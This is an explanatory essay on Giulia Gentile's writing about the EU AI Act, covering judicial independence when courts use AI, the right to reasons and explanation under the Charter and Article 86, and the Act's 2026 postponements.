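# Giulia Gentile on the EU AI Act and the protection of fundamental rights

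## What is the EU AI Act, and what has Giulia Gentile written about it?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council (the body of member-state governments) adopted it in 2024. The Act takes a risk-based approach. It bans a few uses of AI outright, puts heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and imposes light duties or none on the rest. Many of the high-risk uses are in state functions such as policing, border control, welfare decisions and judging. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already set rules on how public authorities must treat people in those situations. Giulia Gentile's work on the Act is mostly about how the Act and the Charter fit together.

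Gentile, a lecturer at Essex Law School since 2023, came to AI through the law of remedies. Essex Law School's profile page, *Dr Giulia Gentile*, lists a doctoral thesis on what "effectiveness" means in EU law and two volumes on Article 47 of the Charter, edited with Matteo Bonelli and Mariolina Eliantonio. Article 47 expresses the principle of effective judicial protection, which requires that people whose EU rights an authority has breached have a real remedy before an independent court. Gentile has also worked on enforcement, including a 2022 article with Orla Lynskey on how national regulators apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, across borders. Building on this work, Gentile asks of the AI Act whether a person affected by an automated decision can challenge it in court, and whether that court is independent of whoever built its software.

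### How the Act works

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Samman and De Vanssay (2024), in *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence*, describe four tiers built on that idea. Prohibited practices include social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems carry the bulk of the Act's duties. A third group carries only duties of openness: a chatbot's users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, for instance. Everything else is free of specific duties. (A separate chapter deals with general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT.)

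An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy or a surgical robot. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Nearly everything Gentile discusses falls under Annex III.

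A listed system can still escape the high-risk label through what Samman and De Vanssay call "the filter". The provider has to show that the system does not materially influence a decision, because it does at least one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment;
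- it prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider makes this judgement itself, though the authorities can re-examine it later. Article 6 closes the filter to any system that profiles people.

The AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers, whose definitions here come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a company sells a fraud-scoring tool to a welfare ministry, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. If the ministry commissions its own tool and runs it under its own name, it is both. Most of the duties fall on providers, who must manage risks, meet quality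 criteria for training data, keep technical documentation and logs, write usable instructions, and design the system so that humans can oversee it. Deployers have fewer duties, although a public body that uses a high-risk system generally has to assess its impact on fundamental rights.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. Under Article 43, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones carry out the assessment themselves, a procedure called internal control. Providers of biometric systems may do the same only if they have followed official technical standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise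 they need a notified body, which is an outside certifier designated by a member state. AI inside regulated products goes through the existing procedure for that product, which may or may not involve an outside assessor. Courts can therefore start using a tool that helps judges interpret the law before any independent body has examined it.

Outside scrutiny comes mainly afterwards, from market surveillance authorities, which are national regulators that can demand documents, ask for source code, order corrections and impose fines. The fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and up to €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. When an EU institution uses the system, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes this role. Article 77 also involves the bodies that already enforce fundamental rights in each country. Paolucci notes in *Fundamental Rights Authorities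 and the AI Act* that member states had until 2 November 2024 to name these bodies, and that Italy missed the deadline.

### A product-safety law that aims to protect rights

The CE marking is the same one that appears on toys and kettles, and the Act also takes its regulatory structure from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard template for product law. Under that template, the legislature sets general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer declares that its product complies, and inspectors police the market. This is why the Act uses terms such as "placing on the market", "withdrawal" and "recall", which sound odd when applied to software that ranks asylum claims.

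The Act rests chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Fink notes in *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act* that the EU has no general competence to legislate on fundamental rights. This largely explains why a law with these ambitions was modelled on product law. A paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treated both the product-law template and the legal basis as constraints that kept a flawed scheme in place.

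Fundamental rights nonetheless appear in the Act from Article 1, which gives its purpose as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and the rights in the Charter. The definition of a "serious incident" also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, alongside deaths and damage to property. But because the Act takes the form of product law, it mainly governs the relationship between manufacturers and inspectors. Product law traditionally offers little to people who have neither bought nor used the product, such as someone whom a welfare system flags as a likely fraudster. The Act's defenders and critics disagree mainly about how much this matters for Charter rights.

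### From proposal to application

Parliament and Council reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Regulation bears the date 13 June 2024, appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules start to apply in stages, and in 2026 the legislature moved the stages that matter most here. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the present dates:

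| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the Annex III list (first set for August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (first set for August 2027) |

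The postponement began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal of 19 November 2025 to simplify how the Act takes effect. The European Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the result became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. (The timeline from European Parliament Research puts the adoption on 29 May, which cannot be right given the dates in the Regulation.) The Regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported.

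The official reason, given in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was that late technical standards and slow-moving national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation.

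Besides moving dates, the Omnibus banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and softened the duty to train staff in AI. It left the Act's basic design unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mostly gave itself more time. Raposo believes the Act regulates too much, so the disappointment is not limited to people who want stronger protection. For someone facing an automated decision in December 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements will not bind the makers of court, police, border or welfare systems for another year. Until then, that person has to rely mostly on older law, including the Charter.

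### Three articles of the Charter

The right to good administration in Article 41 entitles people to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them, to see their file, to receive reasons for the decision and to claim compensation for damage. Fink and Gentile (2023) explain in *Article 41* that the article's wording covers only the EU's own institutions and agencies, and that the Court of Justice of the EU usually reads it that way. But the Court also recognises an unwritten principle of good administration, with much the same content, that binds national authorities when they act within the field of EU law. It confirmed this in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a case about visas that the Dutch foreign minister had refused.

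Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It depends on Article 41, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

Under its Article 51, the Charter always binds EU bodies but binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The Court has read that phrase broadly since *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), applying the Charter to any national measure that falls within the scope of EU law. Fink argues that the AI Act can therefore have a "trigger function". Where the Act regulates a national authority's use of AI, it can bring that use within the scope of EU law and so make the Charter apply.

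An example from Fink and Gentile shows how the three work in practice. An officer refuses a traveller entry to EU territory because an AI system has classed the traveller as a "security risk". If the officer works for a member state, the Charter applies under Article 51 because EU law governs the entry of non-EU citizens. Article 41 does not bind a national officer directly, but the unwritten principle does, and it requires the officer to give reasons. Article 47 entitles the traveller to challenge the refusal in court. But if the officer can report only that the system produced this label, the traveller will have very little to base that challenge on.

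### Gentile's writings on the Act

Gentile has written about the Act in short pieces on particular questions. Essex Law School's publication list includes nothing presented as an article-by-article critique, so readers have to put together any general position from these pieces, which discuss different versions of the law.

The earliest piece is *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence*, an August 2022 essay that Gentile wrote as a visiting scholar at the European University Institute in Florence. In it, Gentile discusses the 2021 proposal for the Act and raises concerns about who would supply and supervise the AI that courts use. Gentile's essay with Melanie Fink, a specialist in EU law at Leiden, followed in 2023 in a collection from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights. They argue that the 2021 proposal provides few rights for people affected by automated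 decisions. In the same period, Gentile co-edited an online symposium on good administration and AI, to which Sanchez-Graells contributed *Resh(AI)ping good administration*.

Cantero Gamito and Gentile (2023), in *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice*, report on a workshop held in March 2023 with Estonian judges, officials and academics. EU rules on AI are only background, but the report is useful because it records what judges in a highly digitised country think of court software and raises the question of whether technical standards could ever secure judicial independence. The lower courts complained of glitches in the software, and some of their judges found it quicker to work on paper.

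The longest piece is a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, a collection on how constitutional rights and limits on power apply to digital technology. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, argues that AI will not cure courts of their backlogs or of public hostility, and compares how American, French, Italian and EU judges have handled algorithms. Despite its publication date, the chapter dates from around March 2024. The version of the Act it cites is the final draft of February 2024, and it does so briefly, pointing to Article 68a as an example of a remedy. That provision, a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, is Article 85 in the adopted law. (The chapter also places the Commission's proposal in April 2022, a year late.)

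Other titles on the list touch on AI and justice more broadly, including *Trial by Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), *Human Law, Human Lawyers and the Emerging AI Faith* (2024) and *Squaring the Circle? Reconciling Artificial Justice and Judicial Independence in the EU* (2026). Three pieces discuss particular provisions of the Act, and all three predate its adoption. The two essays address the 2021 proposal, and the handbook chapter addresses the February 2024 draft.

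## Can courts use AI under the Act and remain independent?

Gentile's 2022 essay takes the part of Article 47 that promises an independent tribunal and applies it to courts that rely on AI. Gentile distinguishes external independence, which means that nobody outside the court interferes with its judges, from internal independence, which means that the judges favour neither party. Most of the essay concerns the external kind. Its standard comes from *A.K.*, a Court of Justice judgment on Poland's judicial reforms. The rules on how judges gain, hold and lose their posts must "dispel any reasonable doubt" that the court is immune to outside factors. (The essay cites the case as C-824/18, which is the number of a later Polish case.)

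### How software could carry influence into a court

The standard covers indirect influence as well as open orders, and Gentile illustrates this with another Polish case. Poland lowered the retirement age of judges and let the justice minister decide who could stay on past it. The Court of Justice held that this breached Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges member states to provide effective legal protection. A judge nearing the new age limit would know that the minister controlled the rest of their career, and that was enough to raise doubts about the judge's independence, even without proof that the minister had pressured any particular judge.

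Gentile argues that AI could expose judges to similar influence, which a government might gain through the data centres that hold court records, the choice of training data or the design of the algorithm. For example, a ministry could choose the past judgments from which a research tool learns and leave out a line of asylum rulings that it dislikes. Judges would still be free to follow those rulings, but the tool would rarely show them. The reforms that bring AI into courts could also harm judges' independence if they cut judges' pay or the courts' budget, or made judges liable in ways that put pressure on their decisions.

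Someone in the court must also understand the software well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Gentile considers training the judges, employing technicians or doing both, and finds no clear answer on how much a judge would have to know. Technicians would need protection from outside pressure, much as judges do. Gentile suggests that judge and technician share liability for damage the system causes, but adds that no liability regime should become a way of influencing judges. The essay leaves open how to share liability without influencing judges. This is hard because a judge who might have to pay for a mistake made after overriding the software has a reason to follow it even when it looks wrong.

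The 2021 proposal made these concerns more concrete, because it let a "public authority" or a company outside the EU provide an AI system. Gentile infers from the case law that neither the government nor the legislature should provide a court's AI, and that a private provider must be free of their influence. Foreign providers also create a risk of surveillance by other states, and Gentile points to the Pegasus spyware and to PRISM, an American surveillance programme. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, has warned that big technology companies themselves could "compromise judicial independence" if courts come to depend on a few AI systems, according to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*.

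Gentile also objects to the number of bodies that would oversee court AI, including notified bodies, the notifying authorities that approve and monitor them, market surveillance authorities and a European AI Board. As Gentile reads it, the proposal set some independence requirements for notifying authorities but none for notified bodies or national competent authorities, so governments could interfere through them.

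### Checking the essay against the 2021 text

Gentile was right about providers. Nothing in the European Commission's proposal stopped a justice ministry from building a tool for the courts. A foreign provider with no importer had to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative's job was to hold documents and cooperate with regulators. The technical requirements were about quality, such as that training data be relevant, representative and free of errors, and that the system resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it. These rules would do little to constrain a ministry that had built the system and was authorised to change it.

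On supervision, Gentile's reading was partly mistaken. Article 33 of the proposal did require notified bodies to be independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. It did not mention the government, so notified bodies had to be independent of it only if it belonged to one of those groups, for example as the provider. Article 30 required notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the notified bodies they approved, but it did not mention the government either. Under Article 59, national competent authorities had to safeguard their "objectivity and impartiality", but they did not have to be independent of anyone. A narrower version of Gentile's complaint is therefore correct, because the proposal did not protect any of these bodies from the government.

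Article 43(2) required providers to assess their own systems through internal control in all the areas listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including the administration of justice, so a notified body would not have assessed court systems. The Commission could have changed this later by delegated act. Self-assessment removes one route for state interference, but it arguably leaves a worse problem than the one Gentile described, because a ministry that built a tool for judges would have certified its own product.

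### What the adopted Act changed

The final text addresses Gentile's concerns about supervision more fully than her other concerns. Under Recital 153, each member state names at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority as its national competent authorities. Article 70 now requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias". This governs how the authorities act, but not who appoints them or who can dismiss their heads, so a ministry department could in principle qualify.

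Article 74(8) is stricter for courts. The market surveillance authority for AI used in the administration of justice must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Those conditions come from the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, which requires "complete independence" and bars the authority's members from taking instructions from anyone. The 2021 proposal had a similar but looser clause that covered policing and migration systems but not courts. Article 74(8) also bars market surveillance from affecting the independence of judicial authorities in any way. A regulator can therefore inspect the software but cannot tell a judge how to use it in a case, and a litigant who thinks the judge relied on it wrongly will have to appeal.

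Gentile's other concerns mostly remain. A public authority can still be a provider, and providers of court systems still assess themselves. The Act regulates the quality of training data but not who chooses it, and it does not settle who may run a court's data centre. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly answers the question about expertise. But the Act does not guarantee the independence of court technicians or specify how they and judges should share liability.

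Gentile also asked which AI systems used in courts count as high-risk. The 2021 wording covered systems meant to help judges with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to a particular case. Gentile thought this might cover only tools that support a decision, or might also include tools that merely search case law. The adopted point 8 of Annex III keeps the quoted phrase and adds systems used on a court's behalf and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, and states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

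Article 6(3) then exempts some of these systems from the high-risk category. The recitals give indexing, searching and translating files as examples of merely preparing an assessment, so a plain search engine for case law is probably exempt. A tool that summarises each side's arguments is harder to classify, because it prepares the judge's assessment but may also determine which arguments the judge notices. The underlying test is whether a system "materially" influences the outcome. Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, finds this very hard to apply to generative AI, because researchers still know little about how its output shapes a judge's reasoning. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so American-style programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend would stay high-risk.

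### Can courts keep AI to administrative work?

Recital 61 relies on a distinction between a court's administrative work and judging. In the "courts as users" half of the handbook chapter, Gentile calls a strict separation "close to impossible". Her example is the seemingly administrative choice to hold a hearing by video or in virtual reality, which changes how the judge experiences the parties' arguments and so may change the result. The evidence for this is thin, because Gentile infers the effect on hearings from research on remote teaching and video meetings, which does not show that judgments come out differently.

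Estonia's Court Information System is a better example. It registers cases, records hearings, publishes judgments and automatically assigns cases to judges. The assignment may follow a simple rule that involves no AI, but the choice of judge can affect the outcome, and whoever controls the rule has some control over that choice. Such software seems to fall outside point 8 because it neither interprets facts or law nor applies the law. Gentile's worry about the executive as provider is also realistic, since an agency under Estonia's justice ministry runs the country's electronic case file.

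At the 2023 Estonian workshop, Supreme Court judges told Cantero Gamito and Gentile that digital filing had cut the backlog and left more time for hard cases. According to an Estonian government factsheet, the average length of civil proceedings fell from 156 to 99 days over five years. These gains came from electronic files and case management, though, and the ministry was not building the "robot judge" described in the press. Lower-court judges, who had a different workload and faulty software, were less impressed. One participant also said that digitalisation puts a kind of peer pressure on judges and affects their decisions, but the report does not explain how. If the participant is right, the pressure comes from colleagues rather than ministers, a possibility the 2022 essay does not discuss.

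In the handbook chapter, Gentile doubts that efficiency of this sort would make courts better or more popular. Much of the public cost comes early, while the benefits come late or not at all. In Britain, she notes, the government spent heavily on digital courts while cutting legal aid, and the programme then ran behind schedule. If automation moves into the decisions themselves, courts become more consistent but give less attention to the individual case. Predictable courts may also be easier for the other branches of government to control, because they are less able to adapt the law to new abuses of power. The chapter connects with the 2022 essay here, because a government would not have to tamper with a tool that already made judges less inventive.

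Gentile also expects opaque systems to damage trust, because people who cannot learn why they lost a case have more reason to distrust the court. She compares this with video refereeing in football, which was meant to end arguments over decisions but led to new ones about the video referee. The empirical support is again indirect. One of the studies behind the claim examined how audiences react when news organisations disclose their use of AI, and Gentile assumes that "the same would apply to digital courts".

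At the Estonian workshop, a Supreme Court judge objected that human judges are black boxes too. The participants broadly agreed that a human can at least explain a decision, whereas explanations from AI are more complex. Language models make that contrast less clear because they produce fluent reasons on request. Carnat cites a study by Liu and Li of judges in Shenzhen, China, who reached an initial decision, had a language model write reasoning to support it, and then revised the text. The parties in such a case receive reasons for a decision that a human made, but these may not be the judge's actual reasons, and an appeal court would have trouble telling whether they were.

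### Does AI threaten independence more than other influences do?

Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, quotes Gentile's sentence about data centres and training data but disagrees with the worry behind it. Górski, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Łódź, argues that independence means freedom from interference, not freedom from the influence of data. Human judges are also "programmed" by their legal training, the databases they search, their backgrounds and their prejudices. A government that tampers with a court's algorithm is exerting a familiar kind of undue influence by new technical means, and technical safeguards can in theory prevent it. AI might even be easier to inspect, since an expert can examine a dataset but not a judge's mind.

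This answers those who think a court using AI can never be independent, but Gentile did not go that far. Gentile and Górski both treat interference by other branches of government as the danger, and both want safeguards. They differ on how much can be left to engineers. Górski calls the protection of the algorithm "more a technical than a legal question", while Gentile asks institutional questions about who builds, hosts and supervises the software. Gentile's position is stronger, because encryption and access controls cannot keep out a ministry that legitimately holds the keys. A change to shared software could also affect every court that uses it, whereas pressure on one judge affects that judge's cases. Górski's point about inspection assumes that someone will hand over the dataset, but Carnat notes that most large language models are proprietary and American.

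Górski's own objection to AI judges is about fairness. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly, and Górski doubts that AI could do this in cases harder than an undisputed invoice. In Górski's view, AI would struggle to follow changing social attitudes, such as how much exaggeration the public accepts in political criticism, and to weigh pieces of evidence against one another. It also could not judge when courts should step in because the political branches have failed. Górski ties these limits to the AI of 2023, so the first two objections weaken as models improve. Better models would not fully resolve the third, because it is partly about what role a court should play in a democracy.

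### Judges who use ordinary chatbots

Gentile's essay, published three months before ChatGPT's release, and the 2021 proposal both assume that courts will use AI products made for courts. Judges have since turned to general tools. *AI the future that is already here*, a post from the UN's crime office (UNODC), describes a 2024 judgment in which a judge in a European country mentioned that ChatGPT had helped determine the remaining lifespan of some solar panels.

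Carnat explains why such use may escape the high-risk rules. Whether a system falls under point 8 depends on the purpose its provider defines, and providers of general chatbots do not offer them as tools for deciding cases. The company that makes the underlying model has separate duties, such as keeping technical documentation, but these were not written with judging in mind. A judge can therefore put a legal question to a chatbot that carries few duties, even though a specialised tool built for judges and tested on legal questions may carry heavy ones. Carnat adds that language models invent legal material at an alarming rate, and that their fluent, human-sounding answers encourage people to trust them. Carnat argues that independence depends on effective human oversight, so that judges do not become "mere validators of algorithmic recommendations".

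Carnat finds a partial remedy in Article 25(1)(c), which places the provider's duties on anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a court used a chatbot in a way that materially influenced its judgments, the chatbot would become a high-risk system with a new provider. An individual judge could hardly write the technical documentation or run the conformity assessment, so Carnat suggests that the duties fall on the justice ministry, as the public authority that introduced the system.

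That reading closes one gap, but it would make the executive the legal provider of a court's AI, which Gentile wanted to rule out. It also fits poorly when a judge uses a chatbot on their own initiative, because no ministry has introduced it. The losing party may be the only person with a reason to object, and will know about the chatbot only if the judge mentions it, as the judge in the solar-panel case did.

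## What can a person do when a public authority decides with AI?

In a 2023 essay, Fink and Gentile considered how an authority's reliance on AI affects the right to be heard, the right to reasons, the right to damages and the principle of transparency. Their main finding was that the 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have made high-risk systems intelligible to the officials using them but given the people affected no right to an explanation. They therefore concluded that Article 41 and the parallel general principle protected people better than the proposed Act.

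### Being heard and getting reasons

An authority must hear a person before it decides, consider what they say and reflect it in its reasons. Fink and Gentile suggest that when the process is automated, a human may still need to be involved in hearing the person. They point to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by machine and, where it allows them, usually guarantees human intervention.

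Fink and Gentile's example is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a planned permit for visitors who don't need a visa. Software will check each application against databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. It will approve applications that produce no match and pass the rest to national officials. The ETIAS rules let rejected applicants appeal, and officials may ask for documents or, as a last resort, an interview. Fink and Gentile argue that Article 41 also entitles applicants to a hearing before a refusal becomes final. But because national officials make the decision to refuse, that right would have to come from the unwritten principle rather than Article 41.

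The duty to give reasons is harder to reconcile with AI. Reasons must be clear enough for the person to decide whether to contest the decision and for a court to review it. In the example of the traveller whom an opaque system labels a "security risk", an officer who can only answer "because the AI system said so" does not give such reasons.

Fink and Gentile do not say what reasons would be sufficient, but two of the Court's judgments give an idea. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the Dutch visa case, the refusals rested on objections from other member states. The Court required the refusing state to name the objecting state and the specific ground and, where appropriate, to give the essence of the reasons for the objection. In *ZZ* (2013), Britain had refused a man entry on security grounds, and the Court held that even state security does not justify withholding the essence of the grounds.

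If the same approach applies to software, the officer would have to tell the traveller that a system flagged them and give the gist of the reason, such as a match with a police record. If nobody can give that gist, the officer would need another ground for refusing entry, though the authority could still use the system to decide whom to question.

### What the adopted Act added

Fink and Gentile read the 2021 proposal correctly. Article 13 required providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and the user here was the border authority. Article 52 required notice to people who interact with an AI system, but the traveller deals with a human officer and so would not have learned that software was involved. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) also describes the proposal as lacking individual rights and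 remedies, and notes that Parliament's March 2024 text contained some.

The traveller's case falls within the adopted Act's high-risk rules because point 7 of Annex III covers systems that assess the security risk posed by people entering the EU. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. For law enforcement, a 2016 data protection directive applies instead and lets member states delay, restrict or omit this information.

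Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must identify who is likely to be affected and how, describe the human oversight, and plan what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. A summary normally appears in the EU database, but border and police systems are registered in a non-public section without the summary, so the traveller is unlikely to see the assessment.

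Article 86 comes closest to what Fink and Gentile found missing. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

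The right has three limits. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. The second limit matters most to the traveller, since border security is an obvious reason for a restriction. But any restriction must comply with EU law, so a member state could not use one to avoid the minimum set in *ZZ*.

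Even without a restriction, Article 86 may give the traveller less than the duty to give reasons. The traveller has to ask for the explanation, whereas reasons should accompany the decision. Article 86 also refers to the elements of the *decision* and does not expressly require an account of how the system produced its output. An officer might reply that the system assigned a high risk score, which was decisive. That describes the system's role and the main element of the decision, but the traveller still could not tell whether the score was wrong. A court might well find such an answer insufficiently "meaningful". The answer is more clearly inadequate under Article 41 or the general principle, because reasons must enable the person to contest the decision.

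*The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, criticises Article 86 as weak on enforceability and accountability. The Act's penalty provisions support this criticism. They list fines for breaches of Article 26 but not for breaches of Articles 27 and 86, so penalties for those depend on national rules. Member states also decide whether, and how far, regulators can fine public authorities.

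Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt (2024) argue in *Citizens’ Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration* that the debate about new information rights should start from existing ones. They examine citizens' existing Charter rights to consultation, access and explanation, and how these interact with Article 13 of the Act. This matters in practice because, although Article 13 gives the traveller nothing directly, an officer can pass on only what the provider has made understandable. Fink and Gentile also thought Article 13 would make explanations easier to give, but recognised that it did not oblige anyone to give them.

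### When the new rights start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act to December 2027, but not Articles 85 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is also postponed. An authority could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, so it owes nobody an explanation under the Act. A claimant could reply that the Annex III list already exists, but the authority seems to have the better argument, because Article 86 requires a system to be both high-risk and on the list.

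Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system that was on the market or in service before the Act's high-risk rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a model reached the market. If a model first reached the market in 2027 and its design is unchanged, a border agency could therefore install it in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

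ETIAS comes under a separate rule for the EU's large databases on borders, migration and criminal records. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of these databases that are on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Whether ETIAS gets this extra time therefore depends on when its AI components are introduced. Fink and Gentile expected ETIAS to start at the end of 2023, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch had been delayed indefinitely. In October, Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) still gave no date.

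The ETIAS components get the 2030 deadline for databases only if they are placed on the market or put into service by 2 August 2027. If neither happens until after 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules should apply at once. Either step is enough, so a component that a contractor supplied in time might keep the longer deadline even if ETIAS itself opened late. All this assumes that the ETIAS software meets the Act's definition of AI, which is doubtful if it only applies rules that humans wrote. Whatever these dates, rejected applicants could rely on the Charter from the day ETIAS opens.

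### Explanations under data protection law

In 2023, Fink and Gentile wrote that it was uncertain whether the GDPR's "right to an explanation" existed and what it would entail. The Court of Justice settled much of that uncertainty on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result.

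The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step is not enough, because the person has to be able to understand the explanation. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result may be one suitable method. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

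The ruling also matters for transparency, the broadest of the four topics in Fink and Gentile's essay. They ask whether people might be entitled to training data or source code, and think the right to see one's file could support this. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not create a general right to either. The traveller would probably gain more from learning which fact triggered the flag. Source code and training data would be more useful to an expert testing whether a system discriminates.

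Data protection law also covers less than the duty to give reasons. The right in the ruling applies to automated decisions under Article 22, but in the traveller's case an officer makes the decision to refuse. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a security label that officers nearly always follow might also count as one. The GDPR also lets legislatures restrict the right of access for reasons of public security, and police processing falls under a separate directive.

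The Austrian case also shows that a favourable ruling may go unenforced. The customer had already won a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had to provide more information, but the Vienna city administration refused to enforce it because it considered the company's answer sufficient. The dispute then went back to court and on to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

### Which national decisions come under the Charter

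Unlike entry at the border, welfare and student finance are mostly national matters, so whether the Charter applies to them may depend on what Fink calls the Act's "trigger function". The Act makes the Charter apply only where a specific provision regulates the activity in question, and even then the Charter may cover only some stages of a procedure.

Fink's example is an authority that uses AI to profile students for loan fraud, inspects some of their homes and demands money back. Articles 26 and 27 regulate the use of the system, so the profiling comes within EU law. Article 86 regulates the explanation of the later decision. Fink speculates that the authority must also meet EU standards on reasons, hearings and remedies when it gives that explanation. National law would probably still govern whether the home inspection went too far or the decision discriminated, unless some other EU rule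 applied.

On this view, Article 86 matters more than its text alone suggests, because it can extend the stricter duty to give reasons to areas where only national law applied before. But this depends on the postponed rules, so until December 2027 a student would need another way to bring a case under EU law. The GDPR is the most likely one, since profiling uses personal data.

Fink and Gentile also ask whether the principle of good administration could bind private companies that work with public authorities or exercise similar power. They take the 2021 proposal's references to the principle as a sign that it might. These references are weak support, because they are in the explanatory memorandum and in a recital about migration, neither of which can impose duties on a company.

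### Complaints and compensation

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain under Article 85, but the market surveillance authority does not have to give the complainant a remedy. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures. General EU product law requires them to have procedures for following up complaints, but the follow-up concerns the product, so an authority could order changes to the border system without anyone reconsidering the decision to refuse the traveller.

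The GDPR gives complainants more rights than the AI Act does. A data protection authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if it does not deal with the complaint or fails to report on progress within three months. They can also sue the organisation that used their data. For border systems, the market surveillance authority will often be the data protection authority, so the traveller would do well to complain under both laws.

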